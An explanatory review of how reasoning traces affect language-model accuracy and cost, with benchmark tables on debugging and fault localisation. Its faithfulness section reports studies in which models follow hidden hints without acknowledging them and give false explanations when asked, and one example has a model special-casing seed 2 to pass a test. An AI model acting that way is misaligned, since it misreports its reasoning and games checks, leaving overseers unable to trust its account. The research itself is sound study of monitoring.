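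The developer's figures suggest that HRBench understated thinking mode's performance more generally. On Hugging Face, the developer lists 65.6% for the same model on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, though HRBench may have used different problems. On GPQA, the developer lists 81.7%, while HRBench measured 54.5%. HRBench also always picked the most likely token, while the developer recommends some randomness in thinking mode and a penalty against endless repetition. The 21.6% is therefore poor evidence that reasoning harms code. The low thinking-mode scores also cast doubt on the gains that the three strategies show over always thinking, since any method that shortens traces would have avoided some cut-offs.

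### The other models

Averages for all six models, again without extra training, show how much depends on the model. Each cell gives accuracy and tokens, and the last column uses the entropy trigger:

| Model | Always thinking | Never thinking | Prompted choice | Router | Direct first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8%, 26,600 | 18.7%, 14,000 | 13.2%, 29,200 | 14.0%, 24,700 | 14.1%, 35,300 |
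| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9%, 16,400 | 42.4%, 5,500 | 47.6%, 12,400 | 44.1%, 14,300 | 45.8%, 21,200 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 36.4%, 19,700 | 24.5%, 800 | 32.9%, 4,000 | 29.2%, 9,100 | 36.8%, 20,400 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5%, 13,500 | 27.0%, 915 | 46.3%, 8,200 | 39.2%, 7,400 | 43.9%, 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.4%, 3,200 | 63.7%, 1,700 | 74.7%, 3,300 | 68.9%, 2,700 | 75.8%, 4,200 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.9%, 8,900 | 72.3%, 2,400 | 80.8%, 7,400 | 77.8%, 7,400 | 74.5%, 10,300 |

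The ten-point error may affect the other models too, but without their scores on each benchmark there is no way to check.

Thinking clearly won on gpt-oss-20B, by 12 points, and on Seed-OSS-36B, by 24. Their direct answers averaged under 1,000 tokens, while Qwen3.5-9B wrote 5,500 with thinking off. Leakage is a likely reason. Turning thinking off seems to have removed most of the reasoning from gpt-oss and Seed-OSS, but much less of it from Qwen. (Since gpt-oss has no off setting, its "never thinking" figure presumably comes from low effort.)

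Prompted choice improved both accuracy and token use on only two of the six models in Ning and colleagues' figures, Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi K2.5, although they describe the improvement as consistent. On the two models where thinking helped most, prompted choice scored 3.5 and 5.2 points lower than always thinking. That can still be a good trade, since gpt-oss-20B used 80% fewer tokens.

HRBench tests one response to one question. In an agent, a wrong choice of mode at one step can affect every later step, and the benchmark doesn't measure this.

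### GPT-5's router and its successors

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that hundreds of millions of people used. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the router chose between a fast model and a deeper reasoning model, so ChatGPT was using two models rather than one hybrid model. The choice depended on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. The first two signals are weak for engineering, because a programmer who hasn't noticed a faulty fix has no reason to switch models or prefer another response.

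Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of worse performance after GPT-5 launched, and that many people blamed the router. Many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, but the router sent some of their requests to a weaker one. The Decoder reported that OpenAI responded by adding manual settings called Auto, Fast and Thinking.

From November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant could decide for itself when to think, while Auto still routed requests between Instant and Thinking, according to an OpenAI explanation quoted by Willison (2025) in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*.

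On 11 December, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes this as a way to save money. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a summary of reporting by Wired, gives another reason. The router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but fewer people used ChatGPT each day, apparently because they preferred a quick answer to a better one. Benchmarks of accuracy and token use don't measure this effect of waiting.

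Paying customers kept the router for longer. In March 2026, OpenAI moved it into a settings menu as "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). With GPT-5.5, Instant could still pass complex requests to Thinking.

With GPT-6, introduced to ChatGPT in October 2026, paying users mostly choose the thinking level themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider that sets the thinking level of a single model, GPT-6 Sol, from Instant to Extra High. This largely fulfils OpenAI's original plan to merge its fast and reasoning models. Automatic reasoning remains in the Business plan, where it can use up the customer's reasoning allowance even while the menu shows Instant, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. GPT-6 can also start its answer while still thinking and add to it later, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release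 notes* (2026) explain, so users can start reading before the trace is complete.

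## What a reasoning trace adds and what it reveals

A reasoning trace gives the model extra computation and a place to keep intermediate results. An engineer can read the trace to look for mistakes, although it may leave out what led to the answer.

### Why written steps can change an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. The model passes the text so far through the stack once to produce each token. Each layer processes all positions at the same time but can use only the results of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can depend on one another within one pass, however long the input is.

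Writing a token gets around that limit. The token becomes input to the first layer, so the next pass can start from a result that took the previous pass all its layers to compute. A 1,000-token trace gives the model 1,000 passes in sequence.

The following Python function should return the longest unbroken run of vibration readings above a limit:

```python
def longest_run(readings, limit):
    run = best = 0
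    for r in readings:
        if r > limit:
            run += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, run)
            run = 0
    return best
```

Suppose an engineer asks what the function returns for the readings 7, 9, 3, 8, 9 and 9 with a limit of 5. If the model answers directly, it has to process all six readings in a single pass. It might well answer 3, because the list ends with three high readings and the function's name suggests that it counts them.

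In a trace, the model can write down both variables after each reading:

| Reading | `run` | `best` |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one new reading. At the end `run` is 3 but `best` is still 2, so the function returns 2. The last row also shows the bug. The code updates `best` only when a low reading ends a run, so it misses a run that continues to the end of the list. Returning `max(best, run)` fixes it.

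A large model could probably handle six readings in one pass. This loop also has a shortcut, since a reader can pick out the runs without going through the list in order. A loop that keeps rearranging five items has no known shortcut like this, and theorists often use such problems to study what a transformer can do without written steps.

### What theory says about written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of solvable problems grows with the number of steps a transformer may write. If n is the length of the input, their results are roughly these:

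| Steps before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve in parallel |
| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known practical example |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can solve, such as following a device through its operating states |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

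A familiar programming problem beyond the first two rows is deciding whether one function can reach another through a chain of calls, which amounts to checking connections in a directed graph. A transformer that answers at once cannot solve this for graphs of every size, but one that first writes out about n² steps can.

The limits in the first two rows depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory. The positive results assume an idealised transformer with simplified attention, modified rescaling of numbers between layers, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

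In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for transformers with fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. They proved that T written steps are enough to simulate any logic circuit with T gates, because each step can record the output of one gate. Their proof allows different weights for each input length, so it also concerns what is possible in principle.

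Li and colleagues then trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. The models solved the task when they wrote out steps, but without steps their accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing. Control models were trained with the same intermediate results as labels but couldn't write them out before answering. They did worse, so the benefit of steps didn't come only from richer training data. The theory also explains an older finding that a model gains nothing from writing a row of dots before its answer, because the dots take up as many tokens as real steps but record no results.

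*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of this research, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps in the limited class in the first row of the table.

### What happens when the trace disappears

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method can teach a model to do without its reasoning trace on problems that need many dependent steps. In the paper's experiments on small transformers, models with two layers could follow about 8 dependent operations in one pass, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. Training a model to write down only some of the intermediate results left its accuracy at the level of guessing.

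A more realistic test let open reasoning models finish their traces, then replaced the text with meaningless filler and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points across four models, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024. Shuffling the sentences of a trace lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as removing the trace. Once the trace is finished, the answer evidently depends much more on the results in it than on the order in which the model found them.

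He and colleagues also cut traces short. Given only the first half of each trace, Qwen3-32B answered 33% of AIME 2024 problems correctly, and the answer already appeared in 38% of the shortened traces. On problems this hard, the model could rarely give an answer that it hadn't already written down.

These losses are much larger than the usual loss from turning thinking off, because the forced answer kept the model from writing out any steps. When Wang and colleagues turned thinking off but let Qwen3-8B write out steps in its visible answer, it lost only about 10 points on MATH500.

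### Comparisons at equal token budgets

*To CoT or not to CoT?*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, found that prompting models to reason in steps helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. It did not cover models trained to reason at length, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

Ma, He and colleagues (2025) challenged long traces more directly in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They filled in the reasoning block of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with the single sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," so the model went straight to its solution. They compared this with normal thinking on seven sets of problems in mathematics, theorem proving and code.

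With no token limit, reasoning first and skipping the trace did equally well on theorem proving, but skipping the trace used less than a third as many tokens. On most of the other tests, reasoning first was more accurate on a single attempt. The gap closed when each method had many attempts and only one had to succeed.

Ma and colleagues then gave both methods the same token limit and forced a final answer when the model reached it. With 700 tokens on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the model scored 51.3% without a trace and 28.9% with one. With around 3,500 tokens, it again scored higher with a trace when each method had one attempt, but lower once each method had two.

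This doesn't contradict the theory, because the model still wrote a solution with intermediate steps after the dummy trace, though it skipped exploration, backtracking and double-checking. The low limits also put thinking at a disadvantage, as they did in Nie and colleagues' tests on school mathematics.

The later *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) shows the same pattern on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. The model scored 68.9% without thinking and 61.6% with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. Its score rose to 67.7% at 2,000 tokens and 76.0% at 16,000. A comparison at one budget is therefore weak evidence of how the two modes compare at other budgets.

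Code was an exception in Ma and colleagues' tests. On LiveCodeBench, thinking scored higher than skipping the trace on single attempts, even with a low token limit. They suggest this is because skipping the trace hardly shortened the responses. That looks like leakage, where the model reasons in its answer instead.

Repeated attempts without a trace worked best when software could identify a correct one. In theorem proving, where the proof checker Lean can do this, direct attempts run in parallel matched thinking with a seventh of the waiting time. On AIME 2025, at least one attempt was correct for 54% of the problems, but the best method of choosing an attempt without a checker got only 33% right. Choosing was even harder for code, because correct programs rarely have identical text, so it isn't possible to simply pick the most common answer.

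### Better answers or earlier answers

A low effort level can look efficient either because the model reasons better per token or because it stops sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, separated these explanations by comparing pairs of runs on the same question at the same number of reasoning tokens. If a run was still going at that point, they closed its trace and took the answer option the model gave the highest probability. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

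At any deadline, a pair of runs falls into one of four groups: both have finished, neither has, or only one of the two has. The overall difference in accuracy is

difference = sum over the four groups of (share of pairs in the group) × (accuracy difference within the group)

For gpt-oss at 512 tokens, lower effort beat high effort by 2.8 to 19.0 points, depending on the model, test and effort level. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to this lead, and pairs in which neither run had finished contributed −1.0 to 3.2. The lead therefore came mostly from committing to an answer earlier, and high effort could overtake lower effort when allowed to finish.

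Carlon and colleagues stated a token limit in Qwen3-14B's prompt, varying it from 512 to 16,384. The prompt shortened traces by 12 to 17% overall, but the size of the limit made little difference. On GPQA Diamond, the median trace length rose only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens across that range. Stating a token limit in a prompt is therefore no substitute for enforcing one in software.

Asking for concise reasoning and an early usable answer worked better, raising accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5% at 512 tokens. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, but accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs in which neither run finished. In those pairs, the reasoning seems to have reached useful results earlier. By 2,048 tokens, the advantage had shrunk to an uncertain 1.0 point.

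gpt-oss was also confidently wrong more often when it finished a lower-effort run than when a high-effort run was interrupted. It gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21 to 36% of answers from the finished runs, compared with at most 12% from the interrupted ones. A router that relies on uncertainty to detect errors would miss many of these.

More reasoning doesn't reliably correct an early mistake. When Qwen's early answer was wrong, 36 to 56% of long continuations still ended with the same wrong answer. If debugging works the same way, a fresh attempt may be more useful than letting the model continue from a mistaken diagnosis. This is still a guess, because the study covers only two model families and its main tests are multiple choice.

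### What readers find in coding traces

*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) examined the reasoning of six models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models were given 100 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical problems that often need several software libraries. Twenty-one graduate students judged the reasoning, three per task. They marked which steps were necessary, whether each step followed from the one before, and whether the steps covered everything in the task. Their agreement was good to excellent.

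The students didn't read raw traces. Raw traces were too long and some models mixed them with the answer, so Xue and colleagues prompted every model to set out its reasoning in numbered steps. The 600 responses contained about six steps each, and many had more than one kind of problem:

| Problem | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 44.5% | A plan to correlate scores with grades never checks for missing columns or invalid scores |
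| Inefficient | 33.5% | The model keeps changing its mind about how to write a search pattern for brackets |
| Illogical or mistaken | 7.5% | A plan to archive some files also deletes the originals, which nobody asked for |

Missing edge cases were the most common specific fault, appearing in 32% of responses. The unchecked end of the list in `longest_run` is an example. Contradictions and misreadings were much rarer, so it makes sense to look first for omissions in the steps.

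Reading a trace can also reveal problems that a test would miss. One task asked for a function that adds a random number generated from a given seed to a count. In its steps, one model treated seed 2 as a special case to match the example in the task. The result might pass a test based on that example, but a reader would immediately see that something was wrong.

Reasoning steps that look complete are weak evidence that the code works. The students judged that DeepSeek-R1's steps covered 98.9% of requirements on average, yet the model solved only 34 of the 100 tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking covered 99.4% and solved 40. The correlation between completeness and failure was −0.22 on the 14 tasks that the benchmark labels hard and −0.10 on the other 86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

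A follow-up test supports the same conclusion, because o3-mini's written reasoning improved much more than its code. Xue and colleagues asked the model to retry 26 tasks that it had failed with flawed reasoning. When they told it what kind of flaw the students had found, its new steps earned a perfect score for logic and 0.988 for completeness, but it solved only one of the tasks. It also solved one without that guidance.

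Changing the number of reasoning steps had no consistent effect. In one case, going from six steps to nine led a model to handle a missing file and an empty table, and the code then passed. In another, cutting seven steps to four removed file reading and writing, and the code failed. Across all the failed tasks, asking for 10 to 100% more steps sometimes helped, but the gains didn't grow steadily with length, and some would probably have come from any second attempt. Cuts of 10 to 30% were often harmless on ordinary tasks. On hard tasks, most models failed after a 10% cut, but each had originally solved only two to five of those tasks.

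### Whether a trace states what drove the answer

A trace can contain correct steps that the model didn't use to reach its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and treats the validity of the steps as a separate question. Training does little to reward faithfulness directly. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that the rewards for Kimi K1.5, like DeepSeek's, depended largely on the final answer.

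In the usual test, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a suggestion that a particular option is right. If the model switches to that option, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. In engineering, a misleading code comment or a bug report that blames the wrong module could have the same influence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that studies by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that models frequently follow hints without mentioning them.

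*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the result, across 12 open-weight models, and checked the trace and the visible answer separately for an acknowledgement of the hint. An acknowledgement appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in both in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of cases, while someone who read only the traces would have missed it in about one in eight.

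Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* that the text of a trace can affect the answer. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the trace giving a reason to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. The obvious choices had appeared in over 99% of normal responses. When the inserted reason was absurd, they appeared in 26% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and about 8% of those from two Qwen3 models.

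When Hao and colleagues then asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave a different explanation. They cited the absurd reason in only 1% to 18% of cases. With a more plausible reason, the rate ranged from 14% for Qwen3-8B to 71% for Qwen3-235B. These rates may not carry over to code, because the questions were matters of opinion and the inserted text was artificial. Still, asking a model afterwards why it changed a line of code is an unreliable way to find out.

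Faithfulness seems to improve when the task forces the model to write down intermediate steps. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with hints that they first had to decode, for example by multiplying large numbers or solving a small logic puzzle. Models that can't decode a hint in a single pass need to do it in the trace. The models also tended to write out the decoding even when they could have done it silently, as long as nobody told them to hide it. This fits the theory of serial computation, although the theory doesn't guarantee that a person will understand the written steps.

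On easier questions, more of the trace may come after the model has settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine open-weight models to estimate when each committed to an answer, and compared that with when the trace stated the answer. The two often differed, most commonly because the model kept reasoning after it had committed. In Carlon and colleagues' study, Qwen3-14B got 50% of MMLU-Pro questions right with no reasoning and 77% with a full trace, so the model can't have needed a trace for many of them. On AIME, by contrast, He and colleagues found that the answer was rarely available before the model wrote it. A long trace on a simple bug may therefore explain less about the fix than its length suggests.

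Most users of commercial models can't check any of this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually show only a summary of the trace. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their study for that reason. A summary might omit the special case for seed 2 or the sentence where the model decided to trust a misleading comment, and the user has no original to compare it with. An engineer can still ask the model to list assumptions and edge cases in its answer, then turn each one into a test. The list is useful even if it doesn't faithfully describe the model's reasoning, because the tests check the code directly.

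## Finding and fixing bugs in code

Debugging involves locating the faulty code, explaining why it fails, writing a patch and checking that the patch works. Reasoning could help with any of these steps, but few experiments leave all of them to the model. Many give it the faulty function, and some let it run the tests. Findings on the value of reasoning differ partly because experiments leave the model different parts of the work.

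### Locating the fault

In a large project, locating a bug is about half the work of fixing it. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents spend an average of 18.5 turns, or 48% of the total, locating the fault before they write their first patch.

Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Program Repair*, measured how much a known location is worth. They took 640 buggy C++ programs from the contest site AtCoder, each with a fix of at most five lines. DeepSeek-V3.2 made up to ten attempts at each bug with thinking off, using two published repair methods:

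| Location given to the model | Bugs repaired with ChatRepair | Bugs repaired with CodeCorrector |
|---|---|---|
| Exact lines | 292 | 295 |
| Surrounding block | 237 | 179 |
| None | 205 | 112 |

Without a location, ChatRepair repaired 30% fewer bugs and CodeCorrector 62% fewer.

SHERLOC provides the most striking evidence that reasoning helps to locate faults. It gives a model a bug report and a list of the project's files. The model has up to 20 turns to open files, search the code, list directories and follow imports. It must then return the suspect lines and a diagnosis in a prescribed format. The main score is recall, measured here as the share of the files needing changes that the model's top prediction covers.

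On SWE-bench Verified, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 Thinking model reached 74.0% recall, compared with 10.2% for the Instruct version, which has the same size and architecture but no thinking mode. Tamoyan and colleagues conclude that thinking is critical for this kind of search.

However, 87% of the Instruct model's runs produced no valid output and were scored as finding nothing. If the other 13% account for all of the 10.2% recall, recall among valid runs was about 78%, slightly above the Thinking model's overall figure. The valid runs may have involved easier bugs. Still, the gap mostly reflects whether a model could keep using the tools and finish with an answer in the right format, so it is poor evidence of how well either model recognises faulty code.

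A model without a thinking mode can also follow the protocol well. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 79.5% with the same tools and prompts, ahead of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 at 73.6%. R1 explored less, and in 10% of cases it named a location without using any tool.

Memorized training data inflates all these scores. The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 81.3% with the full system and 57.9% with no access to the code and all file paths removed from the bug report, probably because its training data included popular Python projects.

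Even an agent at high effort can miss the relevant code. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs*, gave Codex 27 hard cases in which a change to a program had broken one of its tests. Codex, running GPT-5.4 at high effort, repaired 12 of the tests. When the prompt also contained the failure log, the relevant code changes and some related code, it repaired 20. Codex could already search both versions of the project and run the tests, so the added information helped mainly by keeping it from looking in the wrong place.

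### Explaining the fault

Writing down an explanation can help a model find a bug. *RGFL* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) adds explanations to Agentless, an open-source system that repairs bugs in a fixed sequence of steps. In Agentless, a model lists the files and functions that seem related to a bug. RGFL shows the model each candidate separately and has it explain what the code does and how it might relate to the bug. The model then ranks the candidates using these explanations.

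One bug made Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, ignore the user's number formats when it exported a table to HTML. Agentless picked two methods that sounded relevant, one of which sets up the HTML options. RGFL's explanations correctly placed the bug in the method that writes the table, because that method bypasses the usual formatting code.

| Result on SWE-bench Verified | Agentless | With explanations |
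|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked file is correct | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| Faulty functions and classes identified exactly | 36% | 69% |
| Bugs repaired | 258 of 500 | 291 of 500 |

With RGFL, the repair rate rose from 51.6% to 58.2%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points, or the advertised 12.8% in relative terms. RGFL costs about $4.40 per bug, 3.7 times as much as Agentless, so each additional repair costs roughly $49.

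Both systems ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning users can't turn off, so this experiment doesn't test the effect of turning thinking on or off. RGFL also has the model read each candidate file, whereas Agentless selects files partly by name, so some of the gain may come from reading more code.

Wrong diagnoses can make repair agents less likely to fix a bug. Tamoyan and colleagues gave repair agents SHERLOC's diagnoses and had GPT-5.2 grade each diagnosis against the correct patch. With one large Qwen3-Coder model, good diagnoses raised the repair rate from 74.8% to 80.4%, while poor ones lowered it from 38.5% to 31.3%. The bugs with poor diagnoses were evidently harder already. Of the qualities GPT-5.2 graded, the usefulness of the suggested solution was most closely linked to successful repair. A mistaken diagnosis in a model's own reasoning trace may similarly lower its repair rate.

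Telling a model where the fault is often isn't enough for it to fix the bug. Sepidband and colleagues looked at the 209 bugs that their system failed to repair and found that it had chosen the wrong lines in 175 of them. When they supplied the correct lines, the model repaired only 33 more bugs.

### Writing the patch

In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of the two modes. They ran Qwen3-32B on 866 Python tasks from three benchmarks, five times with thinking on and five times with it off. Two of the benchmarks, HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, test code generation by having the model write a function and then use it to solve a harder problem. The third, BugsInPy, contains real bugs from open-source projects. They could reproduce and use 328 of them.

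For each bug, the prompt usually contained the faulty function, its file path, the test command and the source of a failing test, so the model had little need to search for the bug. It had one attempt and, without tools, couldn't look at the rest of the project or run anything.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Thinking off | Thinking on | Median trace, tokens | Runs with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
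| HumanEval Pro | 164 | 71.1% | 76.5% | 3,318 | 2 of 5 |
| MBPP Pro | 374 | 68.1% | 69.5% | 2,221 | 0 of 5 |
| BugsInPy | 328 | 3.5% | 7.9% | 3,469 | 4 of 5 |

Thinking more than doubled the number of bugs fixed, but only from about 11 to 26. The gain on MBPP Pro could easily be due to chance. Thinking did not lower the average on any of the three benchmarks, unlike in HRBench, where output limits probably distorted the code scores.

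Each additional success takes roughly 61,000 thinking tokens on HumanEval Pro, 79,000 on BugsInPy and 159,000 on MBPP Pro, estimated by dividing the median trace length by the gain. The true figures are probably higher, because a few very long traces usually pull the average above the median.

The low BugsInPy scores limit what these results can show about debugging. Huang and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but the model could see only one function and had a single attempt, and a programmer would also miss many bugs under those conditions. They also compressed the model's weights to four bits to fit it on one GPU, which may have lowered its accuracy.

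### Longer traces and what they contain

Huang and colleagues also tested three models that always reason: QwQ-32B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Models that produced longer traces weren't reliably more accurate. On HumanEval Pro, QwQ scored 77.1% with a median of 2,492 thinking tokens, and Qwen3 scored 76.5% with 3,318. On MBPP Pro, the 70-billion-parameter model used 1,452 tokens and scored 65.7%, below Qwen3 with thinking off. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show how reasoning for longer would affect a single model's accuracy.

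Cutting traces short is a better test of that. Huang and colleagues saved complete traces, kept only the beginning of each, and had Qwen3-32B write an answer from it with thinking off. The results for Qwen3's own traces were as follows, with the scores for no trace taken from the main experiment:

| Part of the trace kept | HumanEval Pro | MBPP Pro | BugsInPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 68.1% | 3.5% |
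| First quarter | 72.0% | 67.9% | 6.8% |
| First half | 74.2% | 69.5% | 7.7% |
| First three quarters | 76.2% | 69.3% | 8.7% |
| All | 76.8% | 70.1% | 7.7% |

On BugsInPy, the first quarter of the reasoning trace gave most of the benefit, while on HumanEval Pro most of the benefit came later. The BugsInPy result is based on about a dozen bugs, and with traces from the other three models, the first quarter gave slightly less than half the benefit.

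Huang and colleagues emphasise that keeping half the trace caused no statistically significant loss. But across four models and three benchmarks, the models scored lower with half-length traces in 10 of 12 comparisons, higher in one and the same in one. Halving the trace probably caused a small loss that their tests couldn't detect.

It is also hard to tell in advance when a model should stop reasoning. On one HumanEval Pro problem, Qwen3 wrote a 7,430-token reasoning trace for a 12-line answer, and the finished function appeared only 211 tokens before the end of the trace. Cutting every trace soon after the first plausible solution helped some models and hurt others.

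To see what the traces contained, annotators labelled 3,943 short segments from 104 of them:

| Activity | Code generation | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing or locating a fault | 0% | 46.1% |
| Choosing an approach | 43.0% | 37.1% |
| Checking a proposed answer | 34.3% | 4.8% |

When fixing bugs, the model mostly alternated between diagnosing the problem and planning a repair, and seldom tried the plan on an example. The first two annotators agreed on only 69% of segments, so the exact share of each type of step is uncertain. The sample also left out traces longer than 3,000 tokens, which probably excluded more than half of Qwen3's bug-fixing traces. Checking may be more common in these longer traces.

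### Reasoning compared with better information

Chen and colleagues studied a narrower kind of repair, in which the program has changed and an old test no longer works. For example, the test may need to supply an extra argument that a constructor now requires. They collected 500 such cases from 15 open-source Java projects and gave them to DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking off and with thinking on at high effort. A repair counted as successful if the updated test ran and passed.

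They also tried a third option, with thinking off, in which four prompts in a row led the model through the stages they had found in its successful reasoning traces. Each cell shows the number of tests repaired and the average cost per case in US cents:

| Information in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on | Four staged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure log and changed lines | 223, 0.34¢ | 234, 0.73¢ | 244, 0.47¢ |
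| Failure log and changed methods | 218, 0.41¢ | 229, 0.81¢ | 260, 0.54¢ |
| Failure log and changed files | 304, 0.91¢ | 328, 1.28¢ | 305, 1.14¢ |
| The same, plus related code | 311, 0.95¢ | 334, 1.34¢ | 325, 1.16¢ |

Thinking added between 11 and 24 repairs in every row. The traces averaged about 2,300 tokens, and each additional repair cost 8 to 18 cents. That is many times the average cost of a repair, but very little compared with the cost of a programmer's time.

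Giving the model better information helped more than turning thinking on. With thinking off, showing the model the changed files instead of only the changed lines added 81 repairs. A team whose model keeps failing at this kind of task should therefore check what is in the prompt before turning thinking on.

The four stages contain 14 recurring patterns. Chen and colleagues report how many successful traces include each pattern and how many failed ones lack it. Converting both to the share of traces that include it makes them easier to compare. These figures are for the prompts with the most information:

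| Stage | Pattern | Successful traces | Failed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the failure log | Classify the failure | 64.7% | 67.5% |
| | Identify the broken element | 84.4% | 89.8% |
| | Summarise the cause | 70.1% | 78.3% |
| Analysing the code change | Summarise the change | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| | Match old elements to new ones | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| | Detect changed signatures | 63.2% | 54.8% |
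| | Choose values for new parameters | 16.5% | 15.1% |
| Planning the repair | Break it into steps | 91.6% | 86.7% |
| | Look at similar code | 10.2% | 15.1% |
| | Work out the test's original purpose | 50.9% | 62.7% |
| Writing the repair | Update the test method | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| | Update expected values | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| | Manage imports | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| | Check the result | 10.8% | 16.9% |

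Chen and colleagues suggest that the patterns often missing from failed traces may be critical to success, but most of those patterns are missing from successful traces about as often. Several are more common in failures, perhaps because harder cases make the model reason about more things. The list of patterns is a good description of how the model works, but it doesn't explain why some repairs succeed.

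The staged prompts still beat thinking when the prompt contained only changed lines or methods, and came close to it with all the information included, at 10 to 36% lower cost. The reported costs may be too low, though. With the most information, the four prompts together reportedly produced 387 output tokens, fewer than the 447 from one ordinary prompt. Either the intermediate replies were very short or the figures leave them out.

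The effect of the staged approach also depended on the model, as it helped GPT-5.4 but made Qwen3-Coder worse. Describing all four stages in a single prompt was safer and produced small gains for all three models in every setting.

### Reasoning after direct attempts have failed

Liu and colleagues asked whether stronger reasoning is worth its price on harder bugs. They selected 211 AtCoder bugs of moderate complexity, leaving out those that cheap models had mostly solved. They gave the model the exact faulty lines and up to three failed tests. It had ten rounds with thinking off, then three at high reasoning effort for any bugs still unfixed.

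Their comparison of cost per repair puts reasoning at a disadvantage, since the direct rounds had already fixed the easiest bugs. A fairer comparison is with the last few direct rounds, when the easy bugs were also gone. The middle column below estimates this from their published counts, assuming that every direct attempt by a model cost the same:

| Model | All ten direct rounds | Direct rounds 6 to 10 only | Three reasoning rounds |
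|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75 bugs, $0.013 each | 12 bugs, $0.04 each | 64 bugs, $0.04 each |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90 bugs, $0.24 each | 16 bugs, $0.58 each | 81 bugs, $0.32 each |
| GPT-5 | 175 bugs, $0.34 each | 4 bugs, $4.20 each | 3 bugs, $6.70 each |

Averaged over all ten rounds, direct attempts were cheaper for every model. In the later rounds, however, reasoning fixed about five times as many bugs as direct attempts did, at about the same cost per repair on DeepSeek-V3.2 and a much lower cost on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For these two models, reasoning was worth the money once direct attempts had stopped working.

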